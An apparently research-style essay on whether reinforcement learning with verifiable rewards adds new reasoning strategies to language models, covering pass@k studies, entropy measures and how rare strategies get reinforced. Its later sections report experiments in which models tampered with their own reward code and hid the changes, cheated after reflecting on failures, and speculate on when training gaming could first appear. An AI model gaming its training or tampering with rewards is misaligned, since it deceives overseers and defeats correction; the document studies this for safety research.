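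When training resumed from the 3,000-step model with 16 rollouts per prompt, its maths score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 rollouts, it reached 62.6 in 98 hours and 63.0 in 174. The plateau was therefore partly due to the training recipe. But the average advantage of 512 rollouts at equal compute was only a third of a percentage point, and these are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

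### Counting questions one by one

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. They sampled many answers to each question from a base model and its trained version, and recorded whether each model ever got it right. For most of the models below, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects. For OLMo-2, they sampled 256.

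| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

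Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had changed nothing, sampling luck would still flip some questions, but about equally in each direction. For the second version of ProRL, 223 questions changed and 175 of them were losses. An even split would give about 112 losses, with a standard deviation of about 7, so luck can't explain the difference. The results for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are compatible with no net change.

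The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the base model could already solve. ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. Version 2 failed on 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and solved 5.7% of those it had failed on, so by this measure the rate of gain was nearly as high as the rate of loss.

Wu and colleagues also plotted pass@k for ProRL on individual puzzle types from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Most of the variety in the debate appears in these few results:

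| Task | One attempt, base | One attempt, ProRL | Many attempts, base | Many attempts, ProRL | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2,048 |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% | 1,024 |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% | 88% | 1,024 |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 100% | 90% | 1,024 |
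| One-dimensional pattern puzzles | 1% | 4% | 57% | 68% | 2,048 |
| BoxNet planning puzzles | 2% | 10% | 35% | 49% | 16,384 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 4,096 |

In hard graph colouring, training made rare successes reliable, but the trained model solved no questions that the base model could not. The clearest loss was in power functions, where the base model solved every question within 32 attempts, while ProRL solved 90% within eight attempts and no more in the next thousand.

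ProRL kept its lead to the end of the test in the last three tasks. But with 20 vertices, the base model's score was still rising steeply, from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so more attempts might erase that lead. The leads on pattern puzzles and BoxNet seem more likely to last, since both models were improving slowly.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gains. One is formatting, although they had already rewritten the prompts and relaxed the answer checks to give the base model credit for correct answers in the wrong form. The other is that training makes a model better at combining skills that it already has but performs unreliably. Suppose that a puzzle needs 20 correct steps, each of which succeeds independently. If each step is 60% reliable, a complete solution appears 0.004% of the time and would probably not turn up in 8,192 attempts. At 99% reliability, it appears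 82% of the time. The trained model would then solve a problem that the base model had not, using only familiar steps. The nearest biological parallel seems to be recombination, which brings existing variants together in one individual.

### Training over time, and supervised fine-tuning

Gains can also be temporary. Wu and colleagues tested another 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps of DAPO training, giving it 256 attempts at each question. By step 30, it could solve 13 olympiad problems that it had failed before training, but it now failed 22 that it had solved. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% before training to 79.7%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through training, then fell to 66.7% by the end.

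They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths dataset with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning matched or improved the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and improved it on the two AIME sets.

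The same starting model could therefore learn to solve more problems, most of which the DAPO run did not learn to solve. However, supervised fine-tuning has more information to learn from, since it receives complete solutions while DAPO is told only whether its own attempts are correct.

### Why reweighting alone doesn't explain the losses

The losses may look like a straightforward confirmation of the fixed-stock view, but pure reweighting would not produce them. Wu and colleagues prove this for an ideal update that raises average reward to a target while moving as little as possible from the base model. If c is the base model's chance of a correct answer, the update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor,

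e^β / (1 − c + e^β c)

where β sets the strength of the update. The factor is never less than 1. With c = 1% and e^β = 99, it is 50, so accuracy rises to 50% and correct answers keep their proportions to one another. If such an update acted on each question separately, pass@k could not fall on any of them.

Something must therefore link the questions. Shared parameters are the most likely candidate, because Huang and colleagues found that rewarding one method often makes others less likely. If training favours the method that works on most training problems, problems that need a different method become harder. This explanation is an inference, though depletion of standing variation would also predict it. Wu and colleagues' measurements don't identify methods, so they can't confirm the explanation.

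### What zero successes can establish

Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so a model that fails a problem on every test attempt may still solve it given more attempts. Even random tokens would produce a correct proof if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large. A trained model's solution can therefore be called new only relative to a given number of attempts by the base model.

Suppose that a model fails n times in a row. If its true success rate were s, this would happen with probability (1 − s)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

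s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 1.2% for 256 attempts, 0.29% for 1,024, and 0.037% for 8,192. Even 8,192 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

How often training samples a rare strategy depends on how many problems call for it. ProRL's second version used 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 24.6 million rollouts in 3,000 steps. A strategy with a probability of 0.037% on every prompt would appear about 9,000 times, so it would not be lost in practice. But if only one problem calls for the strategy, and the rollouts are spread evenly over 136,000 problems, that problem gets about 180 rollouts and the expected number of successes is 0.07.

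With a large sampling budget, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. This may inflate base models' scores, because their final answers vary more. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole deficit, since the first version of ProRL also lost 37 problems and gained 16 across three programming sets.

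Perplexity gives some information about questions that one model never solved. Wu and colleagues measured how well the base model and ProRL predicted solutions written by two stronger models. ProRL predicted them less well than the base model on questions it had lost, and better on olympiad questions it had gained, where perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 for solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The gains and losses therefore reflect more than luck in sampling.

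### Three kinds of entropy

Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Token entropy therefore doesn't measure the variety that coverage depends on, because spreading out the token probabilities doesn't bring back the particular solutions that training made rare.

Answer entropy measures how widely a model's final answers vary. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and compared it with token entropy:

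| Trained model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.30, 0.66 | 54.5%, 65.4% |
| DAPO 32B | 0.18, 0.29 | 1.61, 0.61 | 43.0%, 61.3% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.50 | 69.2%, 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 0.37, 0.16 | 0.75, 0.54 | 69.2%, 74.7% |

In the first two models, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell by at least half. ProRL avoided entropy collapse as usually measured, by token entropy, but still lost 163 questions in its first version and 175 in its second. Wu and colleagues conclude that token-level uncertainty is an incomplete measure of exploration.

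A fall in answer entropy is not a loss in itself. Most maths problems have one right answer, so a perfect model would have an answer entropy of zero on them, even if it reached that answer by several different methods. Strategy entropy, which is semantic entropy with correct solutions grouped by method, measures that variety and is the quantity closest to standing variation.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates harmless from harmful narrowing by splitting the entropy of complete outputs. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

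H = h(p) + p × H_correct + (1 − p) × H_wrong

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the other two terms measure variety among correct and among wrong outputs. Suppose that correct outputs have 200 nats of entropy and wrong ones 300. When accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, total entropy falls from about 251 nats to 210, although neither group has become less varied. The model has only stopped making as many mistakes.

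The entropy of correct, soundly reasoned solutions splits further into variety between methods and variety in how the model carries out each method. Standardising the wording of an algebraic proof lowers only the second part. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* counts narrowing as harmful when the range of methods shrinks and the model also either solves fewer problems within k attempts, for large k, or does worse on unfamiliar problems.

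Its experiments used six algorithms to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all 12 models compared, trained and untrained, wrong outputs had higher token entropy than correct ones, even when both were answers to the same questions. Some of the fall in entropy during training is therefore expected as a model makes fewer mistakes.

The range of methods also shrank. The paper measures this range as an effective number of methods, e raised to the strategy entropy, and the trained models retained between 84% and 99.9% of the original number. For comparison, a shift from six algebraic solutions and two by trial and error to seven and one would retain 83%.

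Retention also depends on how many methods the model starts with. If it starts with an effective 1.2 methods per problem, complete collapse onto one method would still count as 83% retention. These percentages therefore can't rule out the strategy-collapse theorem's prediction that a single method takes over.

Models that retained more methods tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 among six trained 3-billion-parameter models and 1.00 among five 7-billion-parameter models. GTPO, which drove token entropy close to zero, retained the fewest methods and had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. These results are the most direct evidence that variety of method supports coverage, but they come from one training run per algorithm, and the paper calls the association exploratory.

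### Newer evidence for expansion

In some later experiments, training enabled models to solve problems that the base model apparently could not. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images learned to navigate mazes. On mazes with at least five steps and two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. Zero successes in 512 attempts puts the original success rate on a maze below 0.6%, so the improvement was at least 17-fold. The trained model approached its own limit on mazes with at least eight steps and four turns.

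*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked maths problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but losses offset more of these gains as training continued. This fits the 300-step run by Wu and colleagues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes instead that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training expands it. The two accounts could both be right for different training recipes, but not as general descriptions of long training.

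The starting model also seems to matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models, while adding teacher guidance on hard problems raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. The average for ordinary training combines large gains and losses. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while for a Llama model on an easier maths benchmark, it fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

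The results show that training can make an apparently unsolvable problem solvable. They are also evidence against the claim that current algorithms usually add more solvable problems than they remove. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the two 14-billion-parameter models had the fewest losses, but they also had different base models and training recipes, so model size may not be the reason. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters.

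### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use problems, selected before training, that the base model never solves in a very large number of attempts. Programming tasks with thorough tests, or proofs that a computer can check, would rule out lucky guesses. The researchers would show the base model a few examples of the required format, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for a gain in ability, and would repeat the training several times to distinguish reproducible gains from chance.

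Researchers would also need to classify the new solutions by method. If the base model uses the same method on other problems, training has transferred or combined existing skills. If the method appears in none of the base model's outputs, even when a prompt describes it, the evidence that training produced a new strategy is much stronger. Pass@k can't distinguish these cases because it measures only whether answers are correct.

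Sampling the base model can't measure very small success rates, but the trained model's outputs could help to estimate them. For each correct output, researchers could divide the base model's probability of writing it by the trained model's. The average of these ratios over all the trained model's outputs, with wrong outputs counted as zero, estimates the base model's success rate. In long solutions, small differences per token multiply into enormous differences in the ratio, so a few rare solutions can dominate the average and the estimate will often be too low. The method would work best on problems with short solutions, where it could distinguish a solution that the base model writes once in a million attempts from one that no feasible training run would sample.

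## Whether a strategy that is never sampled can be reinforced

Training cannot directly reinforce a strategy that the policy never samples, but it can make such a strategy more likely as a side effect. The direct part follows from the form of the update. With N rollouts in a batch, the parameters θ change by

Δθ = (η/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout yᵢ, π(yᵢ) is its probability and ∇ denotes the gradient. The sum covers only sampled rollouts, so a correct proof that the policy could have written but didn't contributes nothing.

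### How rare "never" is

Whether a rare strategy appears depends on the size of the run. A run with 4,096 rollouts per step and 1,000 steps produces about 4.1 million rollouts. If every rollout uses the strategy with probability p, the run samples it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^4,096,000:

| Probability per rollout | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 41 | almost 100% |
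| 1 in 1 million | 4.1 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.41 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.041 | 4% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0041 | 0.4% |

In this run, a strategy is lost in practice if its probability is below about one in 4.1 million. Academic runs are often smaller. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. At that rate, a one-in-a-million strategy would have only a 54% chance of being sampled at least once in 1,000 steps.

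The table's figures are optimistic for two reasons. They hold only if the strategy suits every prompt. If it suits just 1% of prompts, the chance of sampling a one-in-a-million strategy drops from 98% to 4%. They also require p to stay constant, but entropy collapse may reduce it. If p halves every 100 steps, the expected number of appearances falls from 4.1 to 0.59, and the chance of at least one falls to 45%. Half of those expected appearances come in the first 100 steps, so a rare strategy is most likely to be sampled early in training.

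### After the first success

Once a rare strategy succeeds, its rarity does not weaken the reward signal. When k of G rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A lone success therefore has an advantage of √(G − 1), whether the strategy's probability was one in ten or one in a million. This is about 2.6 for a group of eight and 3.9 for a group of 16.

A successful rollout that uses a rare strategy gets the largest advantage when all the other rollouts fail, and this advantage shrinks towards zero as more of them succeed. Training therefore reinforces a rare strategy most strongly on problems the policy otherwise fails.

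One success is usually not enough to make a rare strategy common. In the 4,096-rollout run, a one-in-a-million strategy first appears after 244 steps on average. If each success doubles its probability, the next wait averages 122 steps, the one after that 61, and the strategy becomes common after about 490 steps. If each success raises its probability by only 10%, the waits add up to about 2,700 steps, far longer than the run. This calculation ignores side effects from other rollouts, which could shorten or lengthen the waits. Rarity delays the first update and those that follow, though it does not weaken the first.

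### What searching costs

A better exploration algorithm might find rare answers sooner. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how much such an algorithm can help. The best policy is defined as the one that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of any answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

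In the worst case, an algorithm that reliably finds a near-best policy must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

where d is the number of features that describe an answer. The only alternative is to have the reward function score at least an eighth of all possible answers. With β = 0.025 and d = 64,000, both exponentials are about 485 million, so a C of one million sets the bound. With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, both are about 22,000, and the bound no longer guarantees the full cost of a million samples.

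In the proof, only one of many possible answers is good. The algorithm can find it either by sampling from the base model, which takes about C samples, or by trying different parameter settings until one makes it more likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in d.

The result assumes a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features, as if developers trained only the last layer of a network. It also assumes bounded rewards and an algorithm that learns an answer's features only by sampling that answer. The worst case uses a single prompt, so the algorithm can't generalise from easier problems. The bound therefore limits blind search, but it doesn't rule out the side effects that make unsampled strategies more likely.

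The bound is on the number of sampled answers, which may be much larger than the number that need a reward. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that draws many samples but obtains rewards for relatively few of them. So a rare answer may take many samples to generate even when few answers need to be checked.

Feedback on partial answers can greatly shorten the search for a correct one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study answers of N tokens with k possible choices for each token. If the base model does no better than random guessing on a problem, finding the one correct answer takes on the order of k^N attempts when the checker scores only complete answers, but on the order of N × k checks when it scores every token. With ten choices and 20 tokens, that is 10²⁰ attempts compared with 200 checks.

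In the simulation, problems that started with almost no chance of a correct answer stayed there under final-answer rewards, but their chance rose under token-by-token rewards. The proof also assumes fixed features and a clear margin between the correct token and its alternatives. For real mathematics, a checker that reliably judges every unfinished proof would be much harder to build than one that compares final answers.

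### Losing a strategy that was common

Training can also make a common strategy rare. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy gradient then makes this answer exponentially rare while average reward keeps rising. The policy eventually recovers, but only after exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so the result doesn't depend on sampling noise or shared parameters.

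A smaller example shows how the response with the highest reward can become less likely. A full solution earns a reward of 1, a partial solution earns 0.9 and a failure earns nothing. The policy produces these with probabilities of 17%, 70% and 13%, so the average reward is 0.80. Ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which gives +0.034, +0.070 and −0.104. The average change, weighted by probability, is +0.041. The full solution's logit rises by less than that, so its probability falls. Average reward still rises because partial solutions replace failures.

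With partial credit, a common answer that scores fairly well can displace a better one. This could not happen with separate parameters and a right-or-wrong reward, because the average reward on a prompt would equal the chance of a correct answer.

A fixed KL penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it has to be weak to let the policy improve enough, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become very rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead recommend strongly penalising the policy for moving away from a recent copy of itself, and updating that copy regularly. In their idealised version, every intermediate policy gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model does on most prompts. NVIDIA's ProRL runs updated their reference copy in a similar way.

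### How updates reach unsampled strategies

In a lookup table with one entry per answer, an update cannot favour one unsampled answer over another. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the logits of unsampled answers do not move at all. Their probabilities change only because all probabilities must add up to 1. To first order, the log-probability of every unsampled answer changes by

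−(η/G) Σ Aᵢ π(yᵢ)

The unsampled answers all become less likely if the rewarded answers were more common than the punished ones, and they all become more likely if a common answer was wrong.

In a neural network, training can raise or lower the probability of a rollout that was never sampled, because the coupling between rollouts that Huang and colleagues describe in their work on strategy collapse does not require both to be in the batch. Reinforcing rollout j changes the log-probability of an unsampled rollout i by about ηAⱼ(Uᵢ · Uⱼ), so the direction of the change depends on how the gradients Uᵢ and Uⱼ overlap.

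Small side effects can accumulate to make a rare strategy much more likely. Raising its probability from one in a billion to one in a million requires a gain of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in log-probability. If side effects add 0.01 per step, this takes about 690 steps, and direct reinforcement then becomes likely. For a particular text of 1,000 tokens, the same gain averages only 0.007 per token. Side effects of the same size in the other direction would make the strategy a thousand times rarer over the same number of steps.

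The formula holds only for small updates, and the overlaps change as the parameters move, so it cannot predict a whole run from the first step. It does suggest that the unsampled strategies most similar to a rewarded one should gain the most probability, because solutions that use the same method tend to overlap most. A very different strategy may gain nothing or become rarer.

### Generalisation from rewarded relatives

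Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) showed this kind of spread between forms of cheating. Researchers trained a model on a sequence of tasks that each rewarded some form of dishonesty. The early tasks rewarded agreeing with the user's political views, and a later one rewarded making unfinished work look complete. The researchers then tested the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it could alter the code that calculated its own reward.

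The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of those 45. A comparison model that had not trained on the sequence of related tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.003%, so by these estimates the training increased the rate at least 45-fold.

In a batch of 4,096 rollouts, a rate of 0.14% would produce five or six cases of tampering, enough for direct reinforcement to begin at once. Even a rate of 0.003% would produce about 120 cases over the 4.1 million rollouts in the example run. So although the experiment shows that rewarding related behaviour can make tampering much more common, it does not show that the original model would never have sampled it in training.

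Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced tampering, so the link between the behaviours worked in both directions, but some tampering remained. Adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The setting was artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how often the production models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions. The experiment also did not measure gradient overlap, so the overlap formula is a plausible but untested explanation of the result.

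### Reflection within a rollout

A policy that never uses a strategy on its first attempt may use it after several failures. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this on OpenAI models with ordinary safety training, using some of the same tasks. After each unsuccessful attempt, they showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the model's context, but its parameters did not change.

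On a task that rewarded making unfinished work look complete, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts. With feedback and reflection, it cheated in 2% of rollouts, each of which had at most ten attempts. Zero cases in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.03%, and at that rate it would take about 67 independent attempts to reach 2%. Most of the increase must therefore come from the feedback and reflection rather than from the extra attempts. More capable models cheated sooner and more often, in up to 97% of rollouts.

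Reflection had limits, however. Without further training, it never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the reward calculation itself.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then used reflection to collect training data. They let GPT-4o mini make up to five attempts per rollout, kept the attempt that earned a high reward, and fine-tuned the model on it before moving to the next task. When they later tested the model without reflection, reward tampering appeared in two of three runs. It never appeared when they collected data from single attempts, though two of those three runs stopped early because they produced too few successful examples. In the two runs where tampering appeared, the model had learned to use a strategy without feedback that it had first found with feedback.

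These were small experiments with one model, high variance and tasks on which only cheating earned a high reward. They still show that a strategy can have a negligible probability given the original prompt but a substantial one given the prompt plus a record of failed attempts, so a claim that a strategy is "never sampled" has to specify the context. If the training itself allows repeated attempts, the second probability determines whether the strategy gets reinforced.

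### Composition of known skills

Training can also assemble a strategy from parts. As in the 20-step puzzle, practice that makes each step more reliable can make a complete solution common, even if the policy never sampled that solution during practice.

This assumes that the policy uses each skill as readily in combination as alone, which is often false. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that required both. Accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

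In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. They trained another version on sequences in which each operation acted on the result of the last. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved it on single operations. Training on single operations gave only small gains on sequences of insertions, and little or no gain when insertions and deletions alternated.

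The gap was widest when the model had to work through several branches and merge their results. As these problems grew, the version trained on single operations quickly fell to near-zero accuracy, while the version trained on sequences did substantially better before it also declined. The second version practiced more operations per problem, but this cannot explain the difference, because both versions performed the separate operations almost perfectly.

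He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to compounding errors. In a sequence, the model also encounters intermediate results that may never appear in single-step problems, so practice on single steps may not prepare it for them.

Once a model has some experience of combining skills, reinforcement learning can extend that ability. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs improved accuracy on problems joined in threes. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on the threes, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, generalised to more numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation. Models mastered shallow,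 balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided arrangements.

Experimental results conflict on whether a model needs earlier experience of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve that ability. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the earlier training included two-part problems, but not at all if it covered only the separate skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, concluded instead that models can learn to compose existing skills during reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. A possible explanation is that some models occasionally combine the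 skills before reinforcement learning begins, so those attempts can be reinforced directly.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides the best-controlled evidence for new combinations. Researchers pretrained a small model on simple rules for rewriting symbols. They knew the whole pretraining distribution and could check every step the model wrote. After reinforcement learning with only a final-answer reward, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct outputs helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Because the pretrained model did occasionally solve the held-out problems, direct reinforcement of a few early successes may have contributed.

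### When a whole method is missing

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested what happens when a model lacks a method altogether. Their arithmetic problems came in two types. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. A model can work forward through the operations or backward from the result, and each method suits one type. The researchers taught one group of models only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third group both. They then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems, with these results:

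| Methods taught | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, finding the result | After, finding the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Models that could already use both methods learned to match the method to the problem, mostly within about 40 steps. Models that could use only one became very good at it but did not learn the other. On problems that their method did not suit, their accuracy stayed close to one in eleven, the rate expected from guessing among the eleven possible answers.

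Lucky guesses may have made the missing method harder to learn. If a model guesses at random, at least one of the eight answers in a group is correct 53% of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct answer. The models were also small, and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps. The experiment is strong evidence that a useful alternative does not emerge automatically, but weaker evidence that one cannot emerge at all.

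### Partial credit and outside solutions

Developers can help a model find a missing strategy by rewarding progress towards it. Sun and colleagues used puzzles that required programs in a language they had invented. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in the test set, and ordinary GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward.

They then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. This gave it a signal to learn from, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

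The training clearly gave the model an ability it had not shown before, but the successful strategy may still have been sampled during the long plateau. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four successes in each batch. Partial credit seems to have made complete solutions common enough to sample, and direct reinforcement could then make them more frequent.

Another approach is to train the model on solutions it did not generate. Cai and colleagues repeated a three-step cycle. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, half of which the model could solve occasionally and half not at all. Finally, they used GRPO to make the new methods more reliable. This teacher-guided training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, and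 three cycles require only about 60 worked solutions.

Before training, 538 test cases across five models remained unsolved after 256 attempts. After teacher-guided training, the models solved 226 of these but left 350 cases unsolved in total, so they must also have failed on 38 that they had solved before.

Some of the 226 gains may reflect better formatting or luck in sampling. One of the models, which DeepSeek built for reasoning, solved no 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. This is surprisingly low for a reasoning model, so limits on answer length or problems with the required format may have hidden part of its ability. The general conclusion is more secure, because a teacher's solution can provide a learning signal even when every rollout fails. The lower bound from Foster and colleagues does not apply, since the model no longer has to find the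 answer by sampling.

### Biological sources of new variation

Each route has an approximate counterpart in biology. These matches are inferences, and none of the experiments tested them:

| Route to a rare or unsampled strategy | Nearest biological source | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling it by chance | A very rare existing variant | The variant disappears if its few carriers leave no offspring, but an unsampled strategy keeps most of its probability |
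| Rewarding a related strategy | Selection on one trait that changes another through shared genes | Selection can only use variants that some individual carries, but an update can move parameters to entirely new values |
| Reflecting on failed attempts | New conditions that expose hidden variation | The model uses its earlier scores to decide what to try next |
| Combining skills | Recombination of existing variants | Skills must pass results to one another, which the policy may be unable to do |
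| Partial credit | Selection of useful intermediate forms | Developers choose what counts as progress, as breeders do |
| A teacher's solutions | Immigration | Immigrants bring the genes themselves, but the policy sees only text and must form its own version of the method |

Reinforcement learning still has no close equivalent of new mutation. Unlike mutations, the side effects of an update depend on what training has just rewarded, and they can raise a strategy's probability repeatedly before the policy first samples it.

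A larger population produces more mutations of every kind, but more rollouts help only with strategies that are already likely enough to appear. If a strategy has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each rollout, an even chance of seeing it once would take about 170 times as many rollouts as in the example run. Rewarding a closely related strategy could achieve the same with no extra rollouts, so for a strategy this rare, the choice of training tasks may matter much more than the amount of sampling.

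## When training gaming could first appear

Selection can favour training gaming only if three conditions hold. The model must be able to reason about how the training software scores its outputs. Some of its rollouts must contain that reasoning. Those rollouts must receive higher reward, on average, than its other rollouts for the same prompts.

A capable language model may meet the condition on ability before reinforcement learning begins. Carlsmith points out that training on text already gives a model much of the relevant general knowledge. The model may lack only the knowledge that this information applies to its own situation. Researchers call having both kinds of knowledge situational awareness, and Carlsmith warns that developers may be unable to tell when a model acquires it.

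The timing depends on how often the policy games its training and how much reward gaming earns. The three cases and calculations below are inferences from the earlier results on rare strategies, not published findings.

### Three starting points

Suppose the policy already games its training in one rollout in a thousand when reinforcement learning begins. A batch of 4,096 rollouts then contains about four examples of gaming, and if they receive higher reward than the rest, training reinforces gaming from the first step. Gaming would spread during the few hundred steps in which most of the entropy disappears, so it could be one of the few strategies left when the policy narrows.

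Gaming may instead be so rare that no rollout contains it before variety collapses. A behaviour with a probability of one in 100 million has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a run of 4.1 million rollouts, and less if its probability falls during the run. Gaming then can't start until developers introduce a new source of variation, such as a task that rewards a milder form of cheating (as in Anthropic's 2024 reward-tampering experiment), a prompt that includes a record of failed attempts, or new training text about how graders work. A long stretch of training without gaming is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the tasks change.

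The policy may also sample gaming that gets no more reward than honest work. An honest program and a hack that both pass the tests get the same advantage, so only drift or side effects can change their relative shares. Under pure drift, a behaviour that starts at one in a million samples has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. The chance is lower if training favours whichever successful strategy is more common, as Rad and colleagues derive for ordinary policy gradient.

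### How a rare behaviour spreads

The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the replicator equation with two behaviours, each step changes a behaviour's log-odds by the learning rate times its lead in average reward over the other. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a lead of 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.05 a step.

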